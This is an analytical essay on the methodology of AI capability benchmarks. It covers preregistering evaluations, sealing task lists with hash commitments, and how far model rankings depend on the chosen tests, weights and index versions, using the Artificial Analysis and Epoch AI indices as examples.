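Ordinary registration offers weak protection when the model is already available, because the evaluator can run the test privately and see the result before registering. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah address this in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. In their protocol, a researcher tunes the analysis on current models and registers it with a rule for which future models qualify. The researcher then runs it on the first qualifying model released after registration.

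Thomas and colleagues had in mind researchers who use language models to label data and can reword the prompt or change the settings until the labels support the conclusion they wanted. To measure how often that would work, Thomas and colleagues chose two tasks with known answers. In one, a model decides whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI. They presume that people wrote all the reviews, since they predate public chatbots. In the other, a model sees a person's food diaries for two consecutive days and says which day had fewer calories. Over the full dataset, the second day is lower half the time.

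They ran 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some prompts were openly biased, such as one suggesting that polished or generic wording is a sign of AI. Whenever a configuration gave a false result on one model, they checked whether it also did so on the next model released.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 0% AI-written | Second day lower in 50% |
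| Threshold for a false result | 3% | 53% |
| False results | 23 | 44 |
| Failed to carry over to the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% interval for that rate | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |

These figures pool all 20 models, most of which were released before the team registered its own plan. The prospective test used Grok 4.20, the first eligible model released after registration. Seven configurations had given false results on the previous model, one on the reviews and six on the diaries. Six of the seven failed again on Grok. With seven cases, the 95% interval for that proportion runs from about 49% to 97%.

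Thomas and colleagues disclose that the model before it was GPT 5.4, which came out shortly before registration and wasn't on the registered list of pilot models. If they had started from GPT 5.3 instead, all five of its false results would have failed to carry over.

Many of the false results on the diaries were probably luck. A fair coin tossed 100 times comes up heads at least 53 times in about 31% of trials. Only two of the 44 results reached 59%, the level Thomas and colleagues give for statistical significance. In the full results, 24% of all valid combinations of model and configuration crossed the 53% threshold, while configurations that had just worked on one model worked on the next model 27% of the time. Tuning on the old model was hardly better than picking a configuration at random. It helped somewhat more on the reviews, where tuned configurations worked 26% of the time, against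 12% for all valid combinations.

That is still a good result for the protocol, because a researcher free to search all 11 configurations could have found a false result on the diaries for 15 of the 18 models that gave valid answers. Waiting for a better model wouldn't have helped much, since four of the six models released after registration had at least one configuration that gave a false result.

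Thomas and colleagues also tried to beat the protocol by registering either the configuration with the most extreme result on the latest model or the one that had worked most often so far. Under both strategies, at least 60% of the false results failed to carry over. When they considered each developer's models separately, at least 50% failed to, though some of these groups were small. To check that the protocol doesn't hide real effects, they resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. These effects replicated on the next model about as often as in a second run on the same model.

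Someone who registered a test on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of only 10.3 days for the next eligible model.

#### From research instruments to capability batteries

The study used models as research instruments to test conclusions about reviews and diets. Nobody has tested whether the protocol would stop an evaluator from picking tasks that favour one system, so applying the results to capability tests is an inference.

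Some of the logic does carry over, since an evaluator can't look up the scores of a model that doesn't exist. But a developer's strengths may last longer than a trick with a prompt. Suppose A and B are equally able overall, and the gaps between their scores on 12 independent tests have a standard deviation of 6 points. An evaluator who keeps the eight tests that suit A best gives it an average lead of about 3 points. If the evaluator registers those eight tests for the developers' next models, the expected lead is

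$$\text{lead} \approx 3\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the old gaps and the new ones. If the old gaps were pure luck, $\rho$ is 0 and the lead disappears. If it is 0.8, A keeps 2.4 of the 3 points. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that $\rho$ isn't always small. Registration would still leave the evaluator free to choose tests that suit a developer's lasting strengths, so it matters that the person choosing has no stake in the result.

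### Sealing the task list

Unlike in a clinical trial, publicly registering an AI test lets developers read the list of tasks and train on them. An evaluator can avoid this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the list instead. SHA-256, a standard algorithm, makes such a fingerprint by turning any file into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

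The evaluator puts the tasks, answers and scoring code in one file, adds a long random string, and publishes the file's fingerprint. After the run, the evaluator releases the file, and anyone can recompute the fingerprint to confirm that nothing has changed. The random string matters when outsiders could guess the task list. Without it, a rival who knew that the list consisted of eight benchmarks from a set of 12 could calculate the fingerprints of all 495 possible lists and see which one matched.

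*Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), a study of prompting, applies the same idea to a plan. The researchers registered a 77,516-byte file on November 3, 2026, under an embargo that could last until July 2027. They ended the embargo when they posted the paper. The paper includes the start of the file's fingerprint.

A fingerprint doesn't show when it was made, so the evaluator also needs a date from an independent source. The developer of PRML, a tool that gets such dates from outside timestamping services, describes its purpose modestly in a 2026 funding appeal on Manifund: "It proves the bar was locked first." Proving that also requires knowing when the run began. *norregel* (2026), a test of models' knowledge of figures in Norwegian law, published its locked plan at 13:53:28 on October 17 and started its pilot 79 seconds later, but readers have to trust the team's own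 record of when the pilot started. If the model comes out after registration, its public release date shows that the plan was registered before the run.

An evaluator could also seal 20 lists and reveal only the one that gave a pleasing result. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted, a registration site, blocks near-duplicate submissions, and that the Open Science Framework makes registrations public when their embargo ends. A registry for capability tests would need similar rules, so that readers could count the lists an evaluator registered but didn't report.

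Publishing the file makes its tasks unsuitable for later tests, because they can then end up in training data. The evaluator could instead fingerprint each task separately and publish a random sample, keeping the rest for another round. Readers could inspect fewer tasks, but the evaluator could use the battery for more rounds.

Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, design an event around sealed tasks. The organisers would publish the rules in advance but keep even the types of task secret, so developers could only prepare broadly. Each developer would commit to a fixed version of its model before the problems came out. The organisers would run every entry with the same software and release the tasks and code afterwards. A sample rulebook limits each answer to 1,000 characters and 30 seconds and makes the overall score a plain average across tasks.

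A model that stays on its developer's servers is hard to freeze, since the developer could change it or send requests elsewhere without anyone noticing. Cruz and Aji would label results from such models as weaker evidence than results from models the organisers run themselves. The Olympiad is still a proposal.

### Registering what would change a risk judgement

Developers also use capability tests to decide how dangerous a model is, and they could register in advance how they will interpret the results. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. Under one item, developers should state what evidence would have changed their conclusion and whether they registered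 this beforehand. None of the three reports gave concrete conditions for a different conclusion. Anthropic published a threshold for each test but didn't say directly how the combined results would raise or lower its judgement of the danger.

Reed and colleagues propose that developers publicly register a set of results that could indicate a substantially higher risk than they expect. The list would be a guide, and developers could revise their interpretation later, since the science is unsettled and there may be good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole. A developer could get such a result and still call the model low-risk. But readers would get more than they do now, because the developer would have to explain its conclusion to people who knew what it had said beforehand.

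The registered results would have to be specific. OpenAI's report used a version of a virology test with one correct choice per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. The test's makers later ran their recommended version, in which a model must identify every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. If OpenAI had registered "a gain of 5 points on the virology test" as a warning sign, o3 would have shown that gain on the recommended version but not on the one OpenAI used.

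### Whether anyone has registered a general battery

As of early December 2026, no general capability battery appears to have run under a full public registration. Several narrower tests come close. The physics study tested three leading models and locked its prompts, predictions, pass criteria and judging scripts before producing any data, but it covers only one subject. The Norwegian law team locked its 916 main items, code and list of models, but only after seeing the results of a first run. *No Task Fails Every Time* registered its criteria before querying the held-out models, but it treats its results for leading models as exploratory and excludes them from the confirmatory totals.

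*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) uses several well-known benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU, to test hypotheses about when step-by-step reasoning helps. The researchers had already seen one model's accuracy on GSM8K and MMLU when they registered the study, and they said so in the registration.

Governments have shown some interest. According to Carro and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has said it uses pre-registration in its own evaluations. In the United States, Defense One (2026) reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was setting up a platform called AITE, with its first evaluations due in August. Outside organisations supply unpublished datasets, developers submit models, and NIST provides common metrics and scoring. The platform addresses secrecy and consistency, but a shared scoring system isn't a registered plan. NIST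 also asked for comments on draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which compares setting criteria in advance to scientific pre-registration, according to the funding appeal on Manifund.

The same appeal reports that 0.0% of 635 benchmarks had anything in the pre-registration field of *Evaluation Cards*, a system for documenting AI tests (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Reuel and colleagues fill in most fields automatically from published sources and leave commitments made before a run to separate registries. An empty field could mean that nobody registered a plan or that the software didn't find it. The typical benchmark also has only 10.7% of the recommended information, so the documentation is thin in general.

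PRML's developer also read 29 case studies from a Singapore government programme for testing AI products, and could work out the rule for passing in only three of them. As the builder of a registration tool, the developer has an interest in finding that people need one, but published the results for each document so that others can check them.

### Objections and replies

Registration ensures only that the evaluator sticks to the task list, which may be badly chosen. Similarly, for safety tests, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that developers should state and justify the assumption that their test tasks are a good stand-in for the dangerous ones. Registration can put that assumption on record, but the assumption may still be false.

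Cruz and Aji concede that the results of a small sealed test could still depend on which tasks the committee happened to pick. They suggest an open call for tasks, quotas for different abilities, and separate results for every task. Critics could also see the reasons for the choice of tasks on a registered list before the scores came in, when nobody yet knew which system their objections would help.

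The tests may saturate before anyone uses them, and the risk depends mostly on how long the wait is. If tests typically last one to three years, as Epoch AI estimates, a battery registered for the next model, perhaps a few weeks away, should usually still be usable. In a battery meant to last three years, some tests would probably saturate, so the registration would need rules for replacing them. Even for a single run, the plan should include a rule for what happens if every system scores above, say, 95% on one test.

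Sealing the tasks hides them from the public, but a developer can still learn them if the model runs on its servers, which receive the questions during the test. After the first run, the evaluator is relying on the developer not to keep them. Cruz and Aji cite a study in which researchers wrote new school arithmetic problems to match those in GSM8K, and the accuracy of some Phi and Mistral models fell by as much as 13% on the new problems. The evaluator can give all the eligible models their first run at about the same time, or draw new tasks from the pool for each round, as the specimen's lottery allows.

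The last objection is that a fixed plan discourages exploration, which matters because a new model's most important behaviour may be something nobody thought to test. Carro and colleagues reply that evaluators can explore freely, provided they say which analyses they planned. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) suggests registering in stages, so that researchers can develop their prompts before committing to the main test. *No Task Fails Every Time* reports its exploratory results in full.

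The reply works if departures from the plan are few enough for readers to follow. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* lists 147 amendments, each with its own record. This openness is admirable, but few readers will check all 147 to see whether any affected the ranking. Seeing the results under the original and amended plans side by side would help them more.

Registration also takes time, and Carro and colleagues advise against using their protocol for very short deadlines or purely exploratory work. Someone choosing a model this week can't wait for a registered test. Registration makes more sense when a developer wants to announce that its next model leads its rivals, or when a regulator has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In both cases somebody stands to gain from a particular result, and the people relying on that result usually can't see how the evaluator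 reached it.

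## Testing how far a ranking depends on the chosen tasks

A registered task list stops the evaluator from choosing tests to suit the result, but another reasonable list might still have ranked the systems differently. Once the scores are in, the evaluator can check how much the ranking depends on the list by recomputing it with one test left out, on other subsets of the tests, with other weights, or on random resamples of the tasks. These checks need only a table of every system's score on every task, so the evaluator doesn't have to run any system again.

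### Leaving out one test

When version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index launched, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra scored 57. In its announcement, Artificial Analysis gives both models' scores at maximum effort on three of the nine tests, which make up 40% of the index:

| Test | Weight in the index | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Opus's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46 | 42 | 4 |
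| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59 | 63 | −4 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68 | 64 | 4 |
| Weighted mean of the three | | 56.4 | 55.4 | 1.0 |

Without FrontierCode, GPT-6 Astra leads Opus 63.4 to 62.6. Without HLE-Diamond, the two models tie at 52.5, and without Terminal-Bench-Science, Opus leads by 4 points.

A short formula shows when this can happen. Suppose Opus leads by $L$ overall and by $d_j$ on test $j$, which has a share $w_j$ of the total weight. Its lead without that test is

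$$L_{-j} = \frac{L - w_j d_j}{1 - w_j}.$$

Leaving out a test reverses the order only if that test contributes more than the whole lead. FrontierCode has 37.5% of the weight in the three-test battery, so it contributes 1.5 points to a 1-point lead. In the full index it has 15% of the weight and contributes about 0.6 points, so Opus would probably stay ahead without it. This isn't certain because Artificial Analysis rounds the published totals, and the true lead could be anything from just above 0 to just under 2 points. The company could check using its unrounded scores.

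The mix of questions inside a test can affect a ranking as much as the choice of tests. Half of HLE-Diamond's questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Opus and Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning half, while Opus led 58% to 50% on the knowledge half. The two models would tie at 58.9 on the three-test battery if HLE-Diamond included only its reasoning questions, but Opus would lead by 2 points if it included only its knowledge questions.

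Dropping tests one at a time also misses the combined effect of near-duplicates. If a battery has two very similar command-line tests, removing either one leaves the other in place, so the ranking may hardly move. The evaluator should also remove both together.

### Ranking on every subset

A battery of $n$ tests has $2^n - 1$ non-empty subsets. The nine tests in version 5 have 511, which a computer can go through instantly, but the 41 benchmarks in Epoch AI's index have about two trillion. For a battery that large, the evaluator can draw a few thousand subsets at random.

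Dehghani and colleagues made this check well known with *The Benchmark Lottery*. They averaged the scores of 55 language models over every combination of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. An earlier study had trained the models, many of which were variations on the same basic design. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different orderings of the top three.

The number of winners doesn't show how often each one won. One model might have come first on 60 of the 70 subsets while the other five shared the rest, in which case the choice of tasks would rarely have changed the winner. With so many similar models, some of the gaps between them were probably small. But any two of these subsets have two tasks in common on average, which makes them more likely to produce similar rankings. An entirely new list of tasks could therefore change the order more.

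The same study applied a drop-one check to Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that handle long inputs. The letters below stand for models:

| Tasks included | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | B | T | L |
| Without text classification | B | T | L |
| Without document retrieval | B | T | L |
| Without tracing paths in images | T | B | L |
| Without nested list operations | S | P | B |

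Model S ranks outside the top three on the full benchmark but first when the list-operations task is left out. It is the best model on retrieval and on image classification. A model that does badly on one task is unlikely to rank first on a plain average, even if few of its users would need that task.

Dehghani and colleagues found that the ranking of 32 image models on the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark also varied with the tasks. Its 19 tasks fall into three groups: ordinary photographs, specialised images such as medical scans, and questions about the structure of a scene. A different model came first in each group. Two of the tasks, counting objects and judging distances, used the same computer-drawn scenes, so those scenes counted twice. Models that ranked higher overall tended to rank lower on the distance task.

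For seven methods of training game-playing programs, the ranking on a single Atari game had an average Kendall's tau of about 0.49 with the ranking over all 46 games, so about five of the 21 pairs of methods were in a different order on a typical game.

Six models lead at least one test in version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, so its single-test subsets alone would produce six winners. An evaluator should therefore report the share of subsets on which each system wins. On the seven subsets of the three tests above, with the published weights, Opus leads on four and Astra on two, and they tie on one.

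### Changing the weights

Opus leads Astra by 4 points on two of the three tests and trails by 4 on Terminal-Bench-Science. If Terminal-Bench-Science has a share $w$ of the weight, Opus leads overall by $4(1 - 2w)$ points, so it stays ahead as long as that test has less than half the weight.

If every split of the weight among the three tests is equally likely, Opus leads in 75% of cases, but many of those splits are unreasonable because they put almost all the weight on one test. A more useful check is to vary each weight between half and double its published value. The result then ranges from a 3.0-point lead for Opus to a 1.6-point lead for Astra, so an evaluator could honestly report either model as the winner.

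Kimi K3.1 Pro trails both leaders on all three tests, so it ranks below them however the tests are weighted. It scored 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, 37% on HLE-Diamond and at most 28% on FrontierCode. Evaluators could list such comparisons separately, because readers can accept them without agreeing on the weights.

### Resampling tasks, subjects and benchmarks

The builder of a battery could have chosen different tasks. To estimate how much the choice affects the ranking, an evaluator can draw a new list of the same size at random from the existing tasks, allowing repeats, and rank the systems again. Repeating this thousands of times gives a distribution of ranks. The meaning of that distribution depends on whether the evaluator resamples individual questions or whole groups of them.

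MMLU has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Suppose one model leads another by 1 point, and exactly one of them is right on 20% of the questions. Resampling questions gives a margin of error of about 0.7 points, so the lead looks real. But if the gap also varies between subjects, with a standard deviation of 6 points, resampling whole subjects and weighting them equally gives a margin of about 1.6 points. The first model is probably better on these 57 subjects, but it might not be better on another 57 of the same kind.

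Statisticians can turn comparisons like this into a range of ranks. For each model, they test whether its gap to every other model is larger than chance would explain. If three models out of 20 are clearly better than it and 11 are clearly worse, its rank is between 4 and 9. Neuhof and Benjamini, in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, adapt the tests behind these ranges to separate the sources of uncertainty in MMLU. They find that rankings vary substantially from subject to subject, and argue that anyone naming a top model must account for this variation.

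#### Agents on nine benchmarks

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, resampled tasks from a leaderboard covering nine agent benchmarks and 54 models, counting the same model at different effort settings as different models. They drew the same random tasks for every model, gave each benchmark equal weight and compared the new ranking with the full one. They repeated this 500 times for each sample size.

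| Tasks per benchmark | Average rank correlation with the full result | Samples with the same leader | Average change in a model's rank | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.79 | 64% | 7.2 places | 94% |
| 15 | 0.93 | 83% | 4.1 places | 82% |
| 30 | 0.98 | 99% | 2.4 places | 63% |

With 15 tasks per benchmark, the correlation was 0.93, but one sample in six had a different leader and the typical model moved four places. A high correlation over 54 models mostly shows that the strong ones stay near the top and the weak ones near the bottom. The larger samples also overlap heavily with the full set. One benchmark has only 33 tasks, so a sample of 30 includes nearly all of them.

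This procedure keeps all nine benchmarks every time, so it can't show what would happen with different ones. For that, Hardy and colleagues split the variation in results into parts. Some differences between models persist across all the benchmarks, while others depend on the benchmark, the scaffold or the task. They define reliability as the persistent part's share of the variation that affects rankings. With rough values from their estimates and a single scaffold, it is

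$$\frac{0.033}{0.033 + \dfrac{0.034}{n_b} + 0.008 + \dfrac{0.240}{n_b n_i}},$$

where $n_b$ is the number of benchmarks and $n_i$ is the number of tasks on each. The 0.034 comes from advantages that depend on the benchmark, the 0.008 from advantages that depend on the scaffold, and the 0.240 from individual tasks and noise.

For an evaluator who can run 135 tasks, taking them all from one benchmark would give a reliability of 0.43, while taking 15 from each of nine benchmarks would give 0.71. Adding tasks to the single benchmark could never raise its reliability above 0.44, because some AI systems would still have advantages specific to that benchmark. The full statistical model gives similar projections of 0.44 for one benchmark and 0.75 for nine.

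Hardy and colleagues also removed each benchmark in turn. Dropping CORE-Bench Hard, where models' scores differed widely and consistently, reduced reliability the most. A battery of nine benchmarks can therefore depend heavily on one of them to tell the models apart.

#### Reporting the range

An evaluator can summarize these checks in one line per system. For the three-test battery, Opus and Astra each range between first and second in both the drop-one check and the weight check, while Kimi is always third. These ranges are more informative than a lead of 56.4 to 55.4.

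The range depends on which alternatives the evaluator considers. Allowing every subset, including single tests, gives a much wider range than leaving out one test at a time. An evaluator who chooses the check after seeing the results can pick one that the favoured system passes, so the registered plan should list the checks too.

### When the choice of tests hardly matters

There is good evidence that many rankings don't depend much on the choice of benchmarks. Epoch AI compared the model rankings from every pair of benchmarks in a set of about 15. Each pair had at least five models in common, and the median rank correlation was 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

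Suppose scores on two benchmarks follow a joint normal distribution with that rank correlation. If two models are half a standard deviation apart on the first benchmark, the second will rank them in the same order about 65% of the time. If they are two standard deviations apart, this rises to about 94%.

Averaging many tests helps further. If every pair of tests has a correlation of $r$, the correlation between the averages of two separate batteries with $k$ tests each is

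$$\frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}.$$

With $r$ at 0.73 and eight tests in each battery, this comes to 0.96. Two evaluators could choose completely different tests from a pool like this and get nearly the same ranking. This is a strong reason not to worry much about which tests are chosen when the gaps between scores are large.

The argument is weaker for models released at about the same time. Mixing weak and strong systems raises correlations, and Epoch AI warns that this affects benchmarks covering many years. Its data on METR's time horizons, for example, covered models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025.

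Two tests can have a rank correlation of 0.8 even if they order the models within each generation in exactly opposite ways. This would happen with nine models, three from each of three generations, if both tests ranked each generation above the one before. Most customers choose among the newest models, and the tests would rank those three in opposite orders.

Correlations with the index itself are higher still, with a median of 0.90, though the lowest is 0.46. They are less informative because the index includes the benchmarks' own scores.

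### Claudiness and other dimensions

If benchmarks all measured the same ability and differed only by noise, changing the list of benchmarks would reorder closely ranked models only at random. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines whether scores also vary systematically in ways the shared ability doesn't explain. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation among models, then the sum that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

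The first component captured about half the variation, with positive weights on all the leading benchmarks. The second had positive weights on tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights on tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Its five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and its five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called this component "Claudiness".

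This second component was only borderline significant when Epoch AI compared it with random data. Epoch AI also estimated many missing scores from similar models, which could have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are. Still, the pattern fits Anthropic's emphasis on agents that write code. It suggests that adding computer-use tasks to a battery would tend to favour Claude models, while adding hard mathematics would tend to favour OpenAI's.

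Recent results show a similar split. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable led 167 to 164, while Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics. The overall lead was also small compared with the revisions to the index. On October 23, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave Fable 5.1 a score of 166 in *The Epoch Brief*, compared with 164 in Lee's article.

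Epoch AI's essay on Claudiness considers two explanations for the large first component. In what it calls the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores could look much the same either way.

In the deep world, almost any sound list of tasks would give the same ranking, even a list of tasks nobody has tried yet. In the contingent world, a ranking would carry over only to abilities that developers had worked on to a similar extent. The essay treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. It would be better to test whether scores on an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark follow the general component, but outsiders can't easily tell what would be unusual because they don't know what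 the models saw in training.

#### Four axes

A four-axis version of the index, fitted in August 2026, gives each model separate values for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, work as an agent, and older question-answering tests. It also includes groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. It predicted scores left out of the fit far better than a one-axis version did.

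The best models scored above every human group on the science axis. On the puzzle axis, they had probably passed the average person but were still behind the experts. They would therefore have ranked ahead of human experts on a battery made mostly of science questions, but behind them on one made mostly of puzzles.

The case for exactly four axes is weaker. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, or about six for each model or human group. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the fit found different axes, so the analysts had to assume that experts were at least as good as generalists on every axis, and that new models usually improve on earlier ones in the same family. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and some older models differently. Including people also makes a single axis fit worse, since people and models find different tasks hard. The results are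 therefore better evidence that people and models differ in kind than that models differ from one another along four axes.

### Stability within a pool and validity beyond it

The checks on subsets, weights and resamples all use tasks already in the battery, so they measure how stable the ranking is within that pool. They don't test whether the ranking is valid beyond it, because every subset has the same faults as the pool.

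Dehghani and colleagues point out, for example, that seven of GLUE's eight tasks involve comparing two or more pieces of text, which suits models designed to process the texts together. Any four GLUE tasks will include at least three comparison tasks. An evaluator could therefore rank models on all 70 four-task subsets, find the same winner every time, and still know little about how the models handle a single text.

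To check whether a ranking is valid, the evaluator needs results from outside the pool. Hardy and colleagues compared their rankings with four other agent benchmarks. A plain average of scores on the original nine benchmarks had a mean rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.46 with the outside results, while their estimates of persistent differences between models reached 0.79. This is encouraging, but three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models. Two of the outside benchmarks also belong to the same families as tests in the pool, so they provide little evidence of whether the rankings hold for unfamiliar kinds of work.

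#### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI went further from the usual benchmarks by giving models tasks that its own staff do. In October 2026 it tested six models on 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The tasks require a model to gather context and use tools, and Epoch AI judges the results by the standards it expects of human work.

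The next comparison, in November, included newer models from both companies. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's index. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task.

Re-ranking the two models on subsets of the index wouldn't reveal this gap unless some of the benchmarks resembled the work Epoch AI does.

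A comparison on so few tasks is also uncertain. If the November comparison used 11 tasks again, and the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on the average gap would be about 17 points, as large as the gap. The tasks come from one research organisation, and tasks from a law firm or a factory might show a different gap or none.

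SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm, built another new battery, GDPx, from 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, finance and law. The firm says it chose the fields where leading models would have the most impact and deliberately left out others, such as government and real estate. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) also ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but calls it bad at software engineering. Software engineering is only one of the 11 fields, so a company that mainly wants code written could reasonably choose a different model from the same results.

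## Changing the task list after publication

A battery that ranks systems well in January may no longer do so by September. The evaluator then has to decide which tests to drop and what to replace them with, usually already knowing which system is ahead.

### Why a fixed list wears out

Saturation and contamination get worse as a task list ages, and people find more faults in the tests as use spreads. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis raised the time limit in its SciCode grader from 60 to 300 seconds because the grader had been failing correct but slow programs. The same update corrected errors in the answer key for AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents.

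Keeping the same task list can also make comparisons unfair. Once the leading systems score near the maximum on a test, their scores have little room to rise while weaker systems catch up, so an old set of tests can make systems look closer in ability than they are.

But every repair to the task list gives the evaluator a new choice. Suppose A leads B by 1 point on an index, and both score 96% on a test with 10% of the weight. The evaluator retires that test and has two good candidates to replace it. A is 12 points better on one of them, and B is 12 points better on the other. Choosing the first would increase A's lead to 2.2 points, while choosing the second would put B ahead by 0.2. An evaluator who has already seen these scores is in effect choosing the winner, even if the stated reason for the choice is good.

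Even a new grader can change a system's score. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that grade three of its tests and updated a fourth test. Most total scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

### The Intelligence Index from January to October 2026

Artificial Analysis changed the list of tests in its Intelligence Index five times in ten months:

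| Version | Date | Added or upgraded | Removed or replaced | Private or held-out share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | Not given |
| 4.1 | June 16 | GDPval-AA v2, Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | IFBench, Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom | About 20% |
| 4.2 | September 4 | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | GPQA Diamond | 40% |
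| 4.3 | September 7 | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | 45% |
| 5.0 | October 27 | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, AA-Omniscience v1.1, CritPt v2 | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam | 60% |

The company said it dropped IFBench, which tests instruction following, and GPQA Diamond because they were saturated. It added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf to bring the index closer to real work, and it raised the private share to make the index harder for developers to game. It announced the removal of GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR without giving a reason, but all three use public tasks, so dropping them fits the policy of raising the private share.

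None of the ten tests in version 4.0 is in version 5 in its original form. Artificial Analysis kept newer editions of four, dropped five, and replaced the tenth, a customer service test, twice. GDPval-AA had the largest weight of any test in June, at 20%, but no weight by the end of October.

Totals from different versions are therefore not comparable. The Decoder reported that the top score dropped from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 came out. Claude Opus 5 led with 63 in early August and scored 51 a month later under version 4.3, although only the index had changed.

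The September changes also altered the gap between two OpenAI models. On September 3, Artificial Analysis reported that the new GPT-6 Astra performed about as well on the index as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It released version 4.2 the next day and reported a 4-point lead for Astra. Under version 4.3, three days later, the lead was 6 points. Astra's 19-point lead on the new Terminal-Bench 4.0 adds 1.9 points to its lead on the index.

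There is no sign that the company made these changes to help OpenAI. It had been preparing parts of version 5 for months, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led version 4.2. It also wrote that it had "deliberately held back updates" to keep the index stable during major launches. That was considerate to developers, but the company still chose when to release the updates, and it did so a day after publishing results for a major new model. If it had announced the date in July, readers would not need to trust its motives.

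### From 3 points to 12

According to Artificial Analysis, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader in version 4.3 and 12 points behind in version 5. The 12-point gap is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46, but its developer, Moonshot, hadn't yet released the weights. The best model that people could already download scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader.

In June, under version 4.1, Artificial Analysis gave the best open models 44 and the best model then available, Claude Opus 4.8, 56, a gap of 12 points. By September 1, on nearly the same tests, the gap was down to 3 points, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Some of this narrowing was probably real, because the gap also shrank on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points in the first months of 2026, and Mozilla reports 5 points for September.

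#### The same models on both versions

The 3 and the 12 may come from different pairs of models, since Artificial Analysis doesn't name the pair behind the first figure. But we can compare GPT-6 Astra and the open-weight model GLM-5.3 across both versions. Astra scored 53 in September and 57 in October. GLM-5.3 must have scored at least 42 in September, since Artificial Analysis ranked it above another open model with 42, and it scored 32 in October. Astra's lead grew from at most 11 points to 25, so the arrival of new models can't be the whole explanation.

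#### A stretched scale

A harder set of tests can spread out all the scores without measuring anything different. One estimate of this effect comes from comparing a model with itself at different effort settings. Between versions 4.3 and 5, the difference between scores at low and maximum effort grew from 20 to 29 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and from 10 to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Multiplying a 3-point gap by these factors (1.45 and 2) gives 4.4 to 6 points, at most half of the new gap.

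This estimate is rough because the new tests may particularly reward effort. Removing contaminated tests could also widen the spread, since a model can repeat a memorized answer without thinking for long.

#### What the new tests cover

Most of the 12 points come from four tests that were new or revised in version 5:

| Test | Tasks or answers | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Points added to the gap |
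|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Public | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
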